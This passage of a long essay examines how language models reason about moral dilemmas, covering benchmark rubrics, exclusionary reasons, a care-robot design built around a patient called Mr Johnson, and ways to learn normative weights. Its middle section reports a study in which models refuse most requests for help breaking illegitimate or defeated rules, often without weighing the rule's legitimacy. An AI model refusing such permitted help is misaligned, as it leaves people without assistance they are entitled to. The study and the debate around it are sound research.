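Suppose a short rubric for Mr Johnson's case gave +3 for noting the danger to people nearby, +2 for considering his dignity, +1 for mentioning trust in his carers, and −3 for recommending that staff tie him to the bed. A response that discussed only the danger and recommended full sedation would score (3 + 3) / 9, or 67%. Half of that score comes from not recommending that he be tied to the bed. Fewer than one in ten criteria in the real rubrics are negative, so they inflate scores much less than in this example. A language model, GPT-oss-120b,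 decided whether each response met each criterion. It agreed reasonably well with human graders, scoring 76.3% in its worst category on a measure that balances missed criteria against false credit.

Chiu and colleagues tested fourteen models on 500 of the dilemmas, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B, and mainly scored the chain of thought rather than the final answer. On average the models satisfied 81.1% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice but only 52.7% of those about identifying relevant considerations. They did worst, at 47.9%, on "logical process", which covers how an analysis integrates considerations and trades them off. (The paper's text gives 41.5% for this, but its model-by-model figures average 47.9%.) In a case about an AI chess tutor, Gemini 2.5 Pro missed that pupils who rely on the tutor may stop thinking for themselves and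 so play worse in their next tournament. This is a missing link between the tutor's effect on thinking and an outcome the coaches care about.

These averages may miss considerations that a model did take into account, because developers of closed models such as Gemini usually release only a generated summary of the chain of thought. Gemini 2.5 Pro satisfied 32.1% of the identification criteria, the lowest figure of the fourteen, but when Zhu and Lazar scored final answers against the same human rubrics, it came first of thirteen models, with 75.1% overall. Longer reasoning may also raise scores. In several families the smaller models outscored the largest one, and Chiu and colleagues think this may be because smaller models write out more intermediate steps and so satisfy more criteria.

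It is also unclear what a good score would be. To check the rubrics, experts wrote pieces of reasoning, each about 500 words long, on 30 of the dilemmas. The pieces meant to be high quality averaged 0.53 out of 1 when they argued for one conclusion and 0.55 when they argued for the other, so the rubrics do not favour one side of a dilemma. But if good expert reasoning scores this far below 1, a model's failure to get full marks is weak evidence that it reasons badly.

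Yaacov wants to draw considerations from several moral theories, but models may handle some theories better than others. On a separate set of 150 cases, Chiu and colleagues told models to reason within a single theory. The models averaged 65.9% for Kantian ethics and 64.8% for utilitarianism, but 58.0% for Aristotelian virtue ethics and 56.7% for David Gauthier's contractarianism, which derives morality from rational bargaining. In Mr Johnson's case, the row about trust came from virtue ethics, so a model that is weaker at virtue ethics might leave that row out or fill it in badly.

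### Does a long list show good reasoning?

Zhu and Lazar argued in June 2026 that *MoReBench* makes models look worse than they are. It compares models' analyses with philosophers' lists of criteria, and a good analysis need not mention everything that could go on such a list. Zhu and Lazar therefore had models write lists too, and used a language model to judge whether each of the philosophers' points appeared in a model's list. On 100 dilemmas, Gemini 2.5 Pro captured 83.6% of the philosophers' content, GPT-5.4 captured 88.0% and Claude Opus 4.6 captured 89.0%. The same three models had scored between 68.2% and 71.9% when they wrote analyses.

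This is good evidence that models can produce most of the considerations a philosopher would. It is weaker evidence that they reason well about a case, because small models captured almost as many considerations as frontier models, even though their analyses scored lower. LLaMA 3.1 8B captured 86.2%, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its analyses scored 18 points lower. Three other models with 3 to 7 billion parameters captured 81.2 to 85.7%, but their analyses scored only 54.1 to 58.4%.

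Capture probably measures something closer to breadth. The prompt asked for at least 20 criteria, and including irrelevant ones did not lower a model's score. Many moral dilemmas involve harm to bystanders, somebody's autonomy, trust and uncertainty, so a model could capture much of the philosophers' content by listing what moral analyses usually contain. Researchers could test this by measuring how much of that content is captured by a rubric a model wrote for a different dilemma. If that rubric captured 60%, for example, most of LLaMA's 86% would reflect general knowledge about ethics rather than attention to the case.

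The figure also depends on how one decides whether two criteria match. Zhu and Lazar ran a second comparison across all 500 public dilemmas, using a numerical measure of text similarity, and found no close match among the models' criteria for 46.5% of the philosophers' points. They rightly caution that this measure is insensitive to moral content and can miss two ways of expressing the same concern. But a language model asked whether two criteria share an "underlying evaluative point" may make the opposite mistake and treat different concerns as the same.

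They also counted the criteria that only the models or only the philosophers had. They chose the 100 dilemmas where the philosophers seemed to have the most distinctive points, and counted a criterion as unique to one side only when both the similarity measure and GPT-5.4 agreed. Across eleven models, 5,748 criteria were unique to the models and 2,542 to the philosophers, a ratio of 2.26. Length explains some of this surplus, because models often wrote longer rubrics. In another sample of 100 dilemmas, GPT-5.4 averaged 36 criteria per case against the philosophers' 23, and it also had the highest ratio, 4.44. But length doesn't explain all of the surplus, since Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote about as many criteria as the philosophers did and its ratio was still 1.63.

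About 80% of the surplus falls into two categories. "Practical wisdom or framing" includes suggesting actionable steps and connecting the reasoning to the conclusion, and "epistemic humility" includes separating fact from assumption. Without these categories, the ratio falls to about 1.4. Zhu and Lazar accept that one could deny that advice on how to reason is a moral consideration. For example, "distinguishes what we know from what we assume" is good advice for whoever fills in the table for Mr Johnson, but it does not add a row to the table.

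One of their examples suggests that the philosophers' distinctive points may matter more to a map than their number implies. Alex, a music journalist, must decide whether to write an anniversary piece about a band whose singer faces credible allegations of misconduct. GPT-5.4 added that Alex's lifelong devotion to the band might bias him, and that he should consult an editor. The philosophers added that another journalist might write the piece if he refused, that the band might not profit from it anyway, and that the other members might be blameless. The first two are attenuators because they weaken the link between writing the piece and benefiting the singer, and a map without them would overstate the case for refusing. A single example proves little, but it would be worth counting how many of the 2,542 points are attenuators.

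### What the rewritten criteria test

Zhu and Lazar's final argument is about how the philosophers worded their criteria. *MoReBench* instructed them to write criteria that most good responses would meet, without tying a criterion to one line of argument. GPT-5.4 checked all 11,450 public criteria against that instruction and proposed new wording for those that failed, and Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted or replaced each proposal. This process changed 44% of the criteria. When the researchers rescored the tested models' original answers against the revised criteria, the average score rose from 70.9% to 89.3%.

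Some of the original criteria were too demanding. In one dilemma, a student wants to bring a German shepherd to college, and the philosopher's criterion was that the response "honestly assesses" whether a small dormitory room is a "suitable and humane environment" for a large, active dog. GPT-5.4's answer failed this criterion but passed one from a model's rubric that only required it to consider the dog's welfare and whether campus life would suit the dog. Giving no credit for that seems harsh. The rewriting also does not seem to have favoured the models that did it, since GPT-5.4 gained 19.6 points and Gemini 3.1 Pro 17.3, close to the average gain of 18.4.

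But making a criterion more general also makes it easier to meet. For a subset of models that Zhu and Lazar examined more closely, scores on the rewritten criteria rose from 52.0–59.3% to 94.2–96.5%, while scores on the unchanged criteria barely moved. After the rewrite, Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0% overall and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2%. Zhu and Lazar take this as a sign that small models can organise moral considerations well. It could equally mean that the new criteria no longer distinguish a good analysis from an adequate one.

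In one case, someone has symptoms that might come from contaminated drugs or from a panic attack. The original criterion required the response to point out that calming techniques would help more if the cause was panic. The new one requires it to recognise uncertainty about the cause and to weigh the limited role of calming techniques against a possible emergency. A good adviser might well omit the original point, and the new criterion is arguably closer to what matters most. But the original specified how one fact would strengthen or weaken one option, as a link on a moral map does, while a response can satisfy the new criterion with a sentence or two of general caution.

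Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models can identify relevant facts, turn them into considerations and weigh them. The first two claims have fairly good support, at least for short written dilemmas. The third is more doubtful, because a rubric of this kind can establish that a response discusses the trade-off but, as they concede, cannot test whether the recommendation coheres with the argument. A model could mention all five rows of Mr Johnson's table, say that safety and dignity must be balanced, and recommend full sedation without explaining why a lighter dose would not do, and its response would still meet most of the criteria a rubric is likely to include.

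### From values to conclusions

An earlier study examined the links more directly. Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, published in August of that year, wanted to know whether models could serve as artificial moral assistants, systems that help people deliberate without deciding for them. They argue that an assistant which only announces the right answer improves nobody's moral abilities, so it must show how considerations lead to conclusions. They describe the required reasoning as a series of steps:

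1. From the description of a case q, the model derives the set of relevant actions.
2. For each action, it works out the probable consequences.
3. For each abstract value v, such as loyalty or fairness, it derives a precept ψ(q, v) that says what the value requires in this case. Some values may require nothing.
4. It checks the consequences of each action against the precepts.

For Mr Johnson, the value of dignity might yield the precept "do not leave him unable to respond to the people around him". Full sedation would breach this precept, but light sedation would not. Repeating this for safety, autonomy and trust could produce most of the links in the table. The approach deliberately resembles Dancy's particularism, because the values stay constant while the precepts vary with the case. However, it has no separate place for defeat. Mr Johnson's impairment would come in at step 3, where it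 affects what respect for his autonomy requires. If a doctor later found that the impairment was temporary, somebody would have to search the model's written reasoning to find which precepts depended on it.

Galatolo and colleagues distinguish two kinds of reasoning in this process. Deduction is working out what follows from premises, as when a model concludes that full sedation breaches a precept it has already accepted. Abduction is proposing the hypothesis that makes the best sense of what one knows. Deriving a precept from a value looks like abduction, because "dignity" by itself does not entail anything about sedatives. The researchers built a benchmark to test both and ran it on popular open models, but not closed ones such as GPT and Claude. The models varied considerably, and their most persistent weakness was abductive moral reasoning.

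That would help to explain how LLaMA 3.1 8B could list nearly everything the philosophers thought important and still write a poor analysis. A model can list "dignity" because the word is common in discussions of elderly care. But to fill in the fourth row of Mr Johnson's table, it has to work out what dignity requires of a carer who is about to sedate him.

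## Excluding arguments before any weighing

A moral map can also include arguments that should not be weighed at all. Suppose Mr Johnson's nephew offers the care home £10,000 to keep his uncle heavily sedated. The money could pay for things the residents need, but that argument should not appear in the table as a sixth row, even with a tiny weight. In Yaacov's design, the moral threshold excludes such arguments before the weighing starts.

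### Ignoring a reason and outweighing it

Joseph Raz gave the standard account of this kind of exclusion in *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975). An exclusionary reason is a reason not to act for reasons of a certain kind. Moore recalls in *Requiem for a Concept* that Raz called the concept the book's "central new idea concerning practical reason".

A judge is hearing a dispute between a builder and a customer, and the evidence favours the customer, say by 6 to 4. The builder offers her money, which she would give to a hospital. If each million pounds added 1 to the builder's side, a bribe of £1 million would leave the customer ahead and a bribe of £3 million would win the case. A judge who reasons like this is corrupt even when she finds for the customer, because she let the money count. An honest judge leaves the money out, so her total stays at 6 to 4 whatever the builder offers. Adams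 argues similarly in *In defense of exclusionary reasons* that stronger feelings about a student do not justify moving the grade even slightly.

Exclusion also differs from disabling, as when fraud deprived Clara's promise of its force. The builder's money would still help patients, and the hospital could accept it as an ordinary gift, but the judge must ignore it when deciding the case. For Adams, a reason is excluded because of the kind of choice someone is making. Such exclusions have limits. A vegetarian ignores how tasty a burger is, but if she were starving she might choose the tastiest meat available.

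Exclusion also does not require a strong obligation. Heuer (2023), in *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons*, notes that obligations can be fairly weak and, like the trivial promise in Ross's example, may give way to other reasons. On Raz's view, some obligations are distinctive because an exclusionary reason protects them against certain rivals.

Moore has long objected that nobody can stop a moral reason from counting in this way. Adams illustrates the worry with a driver who sees an animal suffering beside a road where stopping is illegal. The danger of stopping may outweigh the animal's suffering, but it is hard to see how a law could prevent the suffering from counting. Adams replies that morality leaves much to institutions and roles, which must settle in advance what the people in them may consider. A criminal court, for instance, may exclude a reliable confession because the police obtained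 it illegally. This reply is convincing for judges, and probably for care robots, which also occupy a role. It less obviously helps Yaacov, who wants a threshold that applies universally.

### What the threshold keeps out

Yaacov's threshold screens what the system learns from a local community, the arguments it produces while deliberating, and what other people tell it. In Mr Johnson's care home, the system might learn from past records that staff restrain immigrant residents sooner than others. It might produce the argument that a man who will not remember an indignity cannot suffer one, or the nephew might make his offer. The threshold should stop all three. Yaacov wants it to exclude arbitrary criteria, unjustified reasoning, clearly indefensible outcomes, and norms justified only by local custom or personal preference.

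To build the threshold, Yaacov would first train the system on philosophical literature that rejects relativism, the view that moral standards hold only relative to a culture or a person. He assumes this literature would include the major ethical theories but leaves its exact contents for later work. The system would then study cases in which a sound principle leads to an indefensible result. For example, loyalty to compatriots is a legitimate value, but without limits it could excuse discrimination against foreigners. The system is supposed to learn to recognise this pattern in unfamiliar cases.

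More than one option may remain morally acceptable in a case, because serious considerations support each of them and none clearly dominates. Yaacov calls this pluralism of decisions. A country may reward merit even if this somewhat reduces equality, but it may not discriminate against a religious minority. For Mr Johnson, either light sedation with gentle guidance or waiting ten minutes to see whether he calms down might be acceptable. The system would still use its locally learned weights to pick the option with the strongest support, but a carer who chose the other would not have acted wrongly.

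### One life against five, and against a million

Classical act utilitarianism, which requires people to maximise total well-being, seems to recommend killing one healthy person and using the organs to save five patients. Yaacov treats this as a training case. The theory remains available to the system, but the system learns not to apply it here. The five patients' lives still matter and are a reason to look for other donors, but they don't count as a reason to kill somebody, and a sixth or seventh patient wouldn't change that.

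His other example is a trolley-type case in which the only way to save a million people is to sacrifice one. Some deontologists would refuse, but Yaacov places this refusal outside the threshold because of its "catastrophic consequences". If only five lives were at stake, a pluralist would presumably accept refusal as one of the reasonable choices. The number of deaths therefore determines whether refusal is admissible, whereas the bribe is inadmissible whatever its size.

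This looks like weighing. Let w be the weight of the reason against sacrificing the one person, and v(n) that of the reason to save n others. Refusal is acceptable while the two are fairly close, and unacceptable once v(n) − w exceeds some margin. Applying this test requires estimating both weights, so the system would have to weigh the reasons before it could tell which arguments to exclude from the weighing. The ban on taking organs may have the same structure. If one person's organs could save a million people, many who condemn the surgeon in the original case would hesitate to do so.

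The best reply is that someone else may have done the weighing earlier. A legislature balances deterrence, mercy and cost when it writes a sentencing rule, and the judge who applies the rule does not balance them again. Adams notes that a statute can represent a balance among conflicting values and still exclude considerations from later decisions. Yaacov's training cases could work similarly, with the system rejecting "let the million die" without estimating any weights because its designers had already settled that question.

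Excluding arguments in advance works well in the organ case, because a hospital can rule out killing patients for their organs as a type of act, which its staff can recognise without counting the beneficiaries. But trolley cases with five, five thousand and a million people differ only in number, so the system cannot work out from their structure when refusal becomes inadmissible. Its designers would have to pick a cut-off, and the system could not explain a verdict near it without repeating the weighing they did to set it.

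Yaacov describes the threshold both as a constraint on arguments and as a limit on options, which is part of the difficulty. The judge should ignore the bribe even if the builder deserves to win, so she excludes an argument. In the trolley case, the reason against killing the one person is admissible and stays on the map, and the threshold rules out only the option of refusing. A filter on arguments can operate before any weighing, but a limit on options that depends on how much is at stake would fit better afterwards, as a check on the verdict.

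### Who sets the threshold?

Yaacov holds that morality is objective, and that relativists have no basis for rejecting an oppressive norm that a community accepts. He leaves open whether experts, laypeople or both should guide the system's local learning, but he would admit only judgements that already meet the universal threshold. This protects the system from a community's prejudices, but it also gives great power to whoever selects the philosophical literature. Philosophers in that literature disagree, and some of the deontologists would defend the refusal that Yaacov excludes.

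Lazar asks whether a model's response is reasonable, meaning that it falls within a socially acceptable range and that the model has reasoned well. He does not assume that moral dilemmas have objectively right answers. Following John Rawls, he starts from the fact that citizens of liberal democracies disagree deeply about morality. A careful argument for refusing to sacrifice one person might meet Lazar's standard although it fails Yaacov's. However, what is socially acceptable depends on the society. Where most people accept the persecution of a minority, only the demand for good reasoning could rule out a response that defends it, and it is uncertain whether that demand would be enough.

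Lazar himself doubts that reasonableness is enough for much more powerful systems. Reasonableness allows views he calls suberogatory, meaning permissible but unpleasant, such as a libertarianism built on selfish non-interference. People can live with a neighbour who thinks this way, but a superintelligent system that did so would be harder to live with. Developers could instead align such a system with a demanding conception of moral truth, but Lazar thinks this should terrify anyone who does not share it. He prefers to treat a system that powerful like a state and hold it to public reason, which requires it to justify its actions in terms that the people subject to them cannot reasonably reject.

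Public reason also excludes arguments. A system bound by it could not defend a decision by citing a religious doctrine or a contested ethical theory, even a true one. Yaacov's threshold would face the same test, since many thoughtful people reject his reason for ruling out the refusal to sacrifice one person.

### Rules that do not deserve obedience

On Raz's account, a legitimate rule excludes some of the reasons for breaking it. If a body had no right to make the rule, those reasons should still count, and a system that obeys anyway is ignoring them. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) tested whether language models can tell these two kinds of rule apart. They used Gemini 3 Pro Preview to write 1,290 short messages in which a user asks for help breaking a rule. The rules come from 19 kinds of authority, including governments, employers, landlords and churches.

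In the control cases, the rule is just and properly applied, like a limit on how many people a building may hold. In the others, which the researchers call defeated-rule cases, something is wrong with the rule or there is good reason to make an exception:

- The authority is illegitimate, as when a military junta imposes a curfew.
- The content is indefensible, as when a housing association charges every household equally for a pool that only the expensive section can use.
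- The application is unfair, as when officials fine one street vendor and ignore dozens of others without permits.
- The rule is sound, but the user has a compelling reason to break it, as when someone must cross private farmland before nightfall because a flood has washed out the only trail.

Language models checked the cases and rejected any in which a moderate, impartial person would not immediately see the injustice, and any that involved forgery, which a model might refuse for separate reasons. They also flagged cases in which helping would require dangerous knowledge, such as how to defeat a lock. Two human reviewers each approved 98% of a sample of 200 finished cases.

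The researchers sent the cases to 18 model configurations from seven families. GPT-5.4 judged whether each response gave the user usable help, and its judgments closely matched those of human reviewers. A response that offered only sympathy or legal alternatives counted as a refusal. The table gives refusal rates for one model from each family.

| Model | Just rules | Defeated rules | Defeated rules, no dangerous knowledge needed |
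|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | 66.5% | 42.0% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.2% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.1% | 66.9% | 49.8% |
| Nemotron-3 Super | 96.2% | 67.7% | 47.0% |
| GLM-5 | 96.7% | 74.0% | 55.3% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 100% | 85.2% | 72.7% |
| GPT-5.4, with reasoning | 100% | 90.3% | 81.2% |

Across all configurations, models refused 95.8% of requests to break just rules and 75.4% of requests to break defeated ones, or 59.6% when helping required no dangerous knowledge. The 59.6% figure is fairer because the researchers' own check flagged more than half of the cases as needing such knowledge, although Lazar writes in a later essay that none involved any prospect of harm. The GPT models discriminated weakly, although Lazar calls them almost completely undiscriminating. Where no dangerous knowledge was needed, GPT-5.4 with reasoning helped with 18.8% of requests to break defeated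 rules and none to break just ones.

Models helped most often when the authority was illegitimate (32.9%) and least often when a sound rule had a justified exception (22.7%). The first kind of case requires recognizing that the rule has no authority over the user, while the second requires accepting that the rule counts and judging that something else outweighs it.

A refusal can still be reasonable. When a rule lacks authority, one reason against breaking it disappears, but others may remain. In one case, an emergency doctor wanted to create hidden patient records so that the hospital's software would not report patients' immigration status. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused, partly because duplicate records can lead staff to miss allergies or give the wrong drugs. That is a sensible objection to the doctor's method even if the reporting rule is monstrous.

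Pattison and colleagues therefore separately counted refusals in which the model neither considered whether the rule deserved compliance nor mentioned any independent harm. These made up 2.3% of Claude Opus 4.6's responses to defeated rules and 24.1% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Gemini helped more often than Claude, but its refusals were far more likely to be of this kind.

### Inability or training?

Models considered whether the rule deserved compliance in 57.5% of defeated-rule cases, compared with 4.5% of control cases. They considered it in 56.5% of refusals, which implies about 61% when they helped, so considering the question made little difference to what a model did. Pattison and colleagues conclude that models can reason about a rule's legitimacy but that something overrides this ability. Lazar attributes the override to post-training.

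The measure is too weak to support that conclusion, because a model gets credit for considering whether the rule is binding even if it wrongly decides that it is. The GPT-5.4 judge also gave this credit more generously than human reviewers did. The figures show that models often consider the right question, but they don't show that models recognise that the rule has no authority.

The differences between model families are better evidence for Lazar's explanation. Within each family, size made little difference. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite helped with 39.3% of defeated rules and the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro with 38.8%, while GPT-5.4 nano helped with 10.8% and the full GPT-5.4 with 9.7%. Turning reasoning off left GPT-5.4 almost unchanged, at 9.9%. If models failed because they could not understand the cases, the larger ones should have done noticeably better. Behaviour varied much more by developer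 than by size, which suggests that the cause lies in how each company trains its models.

It does not single out post-training, because companies also differ in their pretraining data and keep much of both processes secret. The study's "GPT-5.4-base" is the ordinary model with reasoning switched off, not a network that has had only pretraining. To separate the two explanations, researchers could give copies of one pretrained network different post-training and compare their refusals. They could also ask each copy whether the rule deserves to be obeyed, without asking for help breaking it. If the copies gave the same correct answers but refused at different rates, post-training would be the cause of the difference.

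## Normative weights and how a system could learn them

After the threshold excludes the nephew's £10,000, the reasons left on Mr Johnson's map still conflict, and the system has to judge the normative weight of each one, which is how strongly it counts in a given context compared with the others. A weight of 3 for preventing harm means nothing by itself, but if respecting Mr Johnson's refusal has a weight of 2, preventing harm counts 1.5 times as much.

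Normative weights are different from a network's parameters, which engineers also call weights. No single parameter represents the importance of dignity. A normative weight is also different from a probability. If Mr Johnson is unlikely to hit anyone, sedating him prevents less harm, but preventing harm matters as much as before. A normative weight also differs from a credence, which is how confident a person is that something is true, for example that consequentialism is the correct moral theory.

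### Doubt and importance

Yaacov's framework does not require credences, but he recommends using them and thinks they can stand in for contributory force, the degree to which each consideration should figure in deliberation. He argues that when serious reasons support several options, people choose without full conviction even though they are not ignorant of anything. He compares such a judgement to a boxing match decided on points.

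The comparison counts against his proposal, because if the hesitation is not doubt, it should not be measured as doubt. A carer may be certain that Mr Johnson prefers the blue cup and that this matters very little. She may be only 30% sure that he can still feel humiliated, but if he can, that is a serious objection to tying him down. Ranking these considerations by credence alone would put the cup first. To rank them correctly, she needs two numbers for each: how confident she is that it applies, and how much it weighs if it does. Doubt and conflict also call for different responses. Doubt about whether he can feel humiliated is a reason to ask his family, but a conflict between two reasons that everyone understands may remain however much more she learns.

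Yaacov could answer that he is redefining "credence", since he says credences in his sense are not merely measures of confidence. That is coherent, but a language model prompted for its credence will probably output a confidence level, so the system's builder would still have to prompt for the weight separately.

Formal work on moral uncertainty separates the score an ethical theory gives an action from the credence given to the theory. *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2026) uses a framework in which each theory t gives an action a score t(a), and a credence c(t) represents the share of a population that endorses the theory, or one person's confidence in it. A common rule then ranks actions by Σ c(t) × t(a). Szabo and Modgil argue that the credences should also vary with the context, and even from one action to another. They imagine a small firefighting robot in a hospital in a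 blockaded country. It can save an unconscious patient in one room or a stock of scarce insulin in another. Its utilitarian calculation favours the insulin, but it has little time to compute and has wrongly predicted that the blockade will last. They therefore multiply utilitarianism's credence by 0.1 when the robot assesses the insulin room, and leave it unchanged for the patient's room.

But the robot's doubt is about the blockade. A convinced utilitarian would share it and expect the insulin to save fewer lives. Treating it as doubt about utilitarianism means that an option can lose even though every theory prefers it, an awkward result that Szabo and Modgil acknowledge. Suppose one theory scores option A at 10 and option B at 9, and another scores them at 2 and 1. If the credences in the two theories are 0.1 and 0.9 when assessing A, but 0.9 and 0.1 when assessing B, A gets 2.8 and B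 gets 8.2. Szabo and Modgil regard this as a variant of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every subgroup reverses in the total, rather than as a fault. Still, a care robot would struggle to justify choosing an option that every theory it consulted ranked lower.

### Adding up the reasons

The simplest way to combine weighted reasons is to add them:

U(option) = Σ wᵢ × sᵢ(option)

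Here wᵢ is the weight of consideration i, and sᵢ is the degree to which the option satisfies it, from −1 (badly violates it) to 1 (fully satisfies it). The following numbers for Mr Johnson are invented. Preventing harm has a weight of 3, respecting his refusal 2 and keeping his trust 1.

| Option | Preventing harm | Respecting refusal | Keeping trust | Total | Total if refusal weighs 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
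| Full sedation | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Waiting | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Light sedation with reassurance | 0.8 | −0.3 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 2.75 |

Full sedation scores 3 − 2 − 1 = 0 and waiting scores −3 + 2 + 1 = 0, so the two options tie. Light sedation scores 2.4 − 0.6 + 0.5 = 2.3, because it is slightly worse than full sedation on safety but much better on the other two considerations.

Suppose a doctor finds that Mr Johnson is delirious, so his resistance reflects even less of a considered wish than it seemed to. The weight of refusal falls from 2 to 0.5, while the options' scores stay the same. Full sedation now beats waiting by 3 points, though light sedation still ranks first. Reducing the dose would instead change a score, because it affects how far the option prevents harm but not how much harm matters.

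Writing the numbers down also lets someone check how much the decision depends on them. The 0.8 for light sedation is a guess about whether a low dose will work. In the delirium case, light sedation beats full sedation as long as that score is above about 0.38, so the guess could be badly wrong without changing the decision.

### Learning weights from choices

Nobody would want to set such numbers by hand for every case, so Yaacov's system would learn them from a community's choices. He expects, for example, that people in places with little crime will put privacy above security, and that people in dangerous places will accept more surveillance. The usual tool is a logistic model, the Bradley–Terry model that Kilov and colleagues used, with options' totals in place of respondents' scores:

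P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(U_A − U_B))

When full sedation and waiting both score 0, the model predicts that people will choose each half of the time. In the delirium case, sedation scores 3 points higher, so the model predicts that people will choose it about 95% of the time. A system can learn the weights from a record of choices by searching for the values that make the record most probable. Developers use the same formula in reinforcement learning from human feedback.

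Even a very long record leaves some things undetermined, including the scale of the weights. Suppose one care home's staff have weights of 3, 2 and 1, and another's have weights of 6, 4 and 2 but are twice as erratic, so that the difference in totals has to be divided by 2 before it enters the formula. Both staffs will make each choice with the same frequency. The record therefore supports the claim that harm counts for three times as much as trust, but not that one home's staff care more about everything than the other's.

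Correlated features are a more serious problem. In the table, full sedation violates refusal and trust equally, and waiting satisfies them equally. Someone who saw only choices between these two options could learn that refusal and trust together weigh 3, but not how to divide that total. A weight of 2 for refusal and 1 for trust predicts the same choices as 1 for refusal and 2 for trust. The difference would matter once Mr Johnson became delirious. If refusal really weighs 2 and delirium cuts it to a quarter, people will choose sedation over waiting about 95% of the time. A system that had learned a weight of 1 for refusal and 2 for trust would predict about 82%. Including light sedation among the choices would help, because it damages one consideration while serving the other.

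People also make choices for reasons that are not on the map. Night staff may sedate residents early because only two staff members are on duty, and a system that learned from their records would infer that the staff give great weight to preventing harm.

### Putting the learned weights into words

In *From Weights to Words* (July 2026), Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas tried to reduce the problem of correlated features. People immediately see that a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State probably wants small classes, and probably isn't looking for a university that comes earlier in the alphabet. A statistical model that represents each option by thousands of numbers lacks this knowledge of which differences matter, so the researchers took it from a language model.

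Researchers gave Qwen3-32B, an open model, pairs of actions from a collection of everyday moral dilemmas and asked for reasons to choose each. The model grouped the reasons into themes and turned the themes into dimensions, each with a name and a description of its two ends. It also labelled which of two actions ranked higher on each dimension. The researchers then matched each dimension to a direction in the 4,096 numbers that another model uses to represent an action. This lets them describe a person's preferences with ten weights, one for each named dimension.

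In the moral study, 450 participants each made 20 choices about which of two actions was "more ethical or understandable". The researchers fitted the model to all but one of a participant's choices and tested it on the one left out. Among the 153 participants who only made choices, the ten named dimensions predicted the missing choice 8.1 percentage points better than ten random directions did. Random directions are easy to beat, but the named dimensions also did at least as well as the ten directions that capture the most variation among the actions, so making the weights readable did not reduce accuracy.

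The other participants could correct the model. After each choice they saw three inferences about themselves, such as that they prioritised moral integrity. Of these participants, 146 could affirm or remove each inference, which raised accuracy by 4.5 points over the named dimensions alone. The remaining 151 could move each inference along a five-step scale from "downplay" to "prioritize", which added 2.3 points. The feedback helped most when the model had seen only a few choices. The researchers used cross-validation afterwards to select the settings on which these gains depend, and they warn that a new subject would need its own pilot study.

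Participants in both feedback groups also preferred the summary of their values that used their corrections. This is weak evidence that the summary was more accurate, because people can endorse a description of their values that is no better at predicting their choices. In a parallel study of film choices, affirming or removing inferences did not improve accuracy (the estimate was −0.7 points), yet participants liked the resulting summaries even more than participants in the moral study had liked theirs.

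The ten moral dimensions are moral integrity, social harmony, informality, adherence to tradition, efficiency, privacy, financial prudence, decisiveness, creativity and preference for structure. Harm, consent and fairness are not among them. The researchers kept the dimensions on which the actions in their collection varied most, which are not necessarily the most morally important. "Moral integrity" is also close to a verdict. If we learn that someone favours actions consistent with good ethics, we still know little about which considerations she thinks make them good. These ten weights could hardly settle what to do about Mr Johnson. Each participant also gets a single set of weights for all 20 dilemmas, which a holist would reject. The method of correction is the useful part for Yaacov's design, because a carer who can read "you downplay refusal" can object to it.

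### When reasons do not add up

Philosophers often test whether a feature matters by comparing two cases that differ only in that feature. If killing is worse than letting die in one such pair, they infer that the difference counts everywhere. Shelly Kagan argued in "The Additive Fallacy" (1988) that this inference depends on the undefended assumption that each feature contributes separately and that the contributions add up to the verdict. If they multiply or interact in some other way, a feature can matter a great deal in one pair and not at all in another. For example, pushing an innocent stranger off a ledge seems much worse than failing to pull him up. But if the person on the ledge is trying to murder you, many people see little moral difference between pushing him and leaving him to fall.

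An additive model can accommodate this if its weights vary with context. The man's attack reduces the weight of the distinction between killing and letting die, much as delirium reduces the weight of refusal, and within each case the reasons still add. However, this makes the weights much harder to learn. A weight learned from cases about strangers no longer applies automatically to attackers. The system also has to learn how context changes the weights, because if they could take any value in each new case, the formula would fit every possible verdict and predict none. With ten features, allowing each pair to interact adds 45 numbers to the original ten, while Wojtowicz and colleagues had only 20 choices from each person.

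A more fundamental objection comes from Isaiah Berlin, who held that liberty, equality, loyalty and justice are all objectively important but have no common measure. Yaacov bases his pluralism on Berlin's view, so it is puzzling how his system can weigh these values. If safety and dignity share no unit, weights of 3 and 2 don't measure anything.

Slightly improving one of two options can test whether they are equal. Suppose that full sedation and waiting seem evenly balanced, and someone finds a slightly safer sedative. If the options had been equal, the safer drug would make sedation the better choice. Most people would probably remain undecided, which suggests that the options were hard to compare rather than equal. The logistic model cannot represent this distinction. When people split evenly between two options, it assigns them equal totals and predicts that the smallest improvement to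 one will shift choices towards it. An experimenter could check this by adding small improvements and seeing whether choices change.

A designer could respond by using ranges instead of single numbers. Suppose reasonable people would put the weight of refusal anywhere from 1 to 3, with harm at 3 and trust at 1. As the weight of refusal rises, the score for full sedation falls from 1 to −1 and the score for waiting rises from −1 to 1, so neither is better on every reasonable weighting. Light sedation scores between 2.0 and 2.6 and beats both throughout, so the system could recommend it without an exact weight for refusal relative to safety. If light sedation were unavailable, the system could report that both remaining options are acceptable, which fits Yaacov's view that a case may have several reasonable answers. Ranges do not refute Berlin, because someone still has to set their limits,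 but doing so requires much less precision than he thought impossible.

A third worry is that some considerations have lexical priority, meaning that no amount of a lower consideration can make up for any loss of a higher one. With ordinary weights, enough small conveniences will outweigh a torture. The moral threshold is meant to prevent this, and very large weights could also do so. If scores move in steps of 0.1 between −1 and 1, giving harm a weight above 60 guarantees that the smallest difference in harm decides the case, whatever the scores for refusal and trust. But giving harm this priority would require full sedation for Mr Johnson, because it prevents slightly more harm than light sedation does. Lexical priority seems plausible for a prohibition on torture and quite implausible for ordinary safety, so a system probably needs both a threshold and weights.

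### Principles, mixtures and rankings

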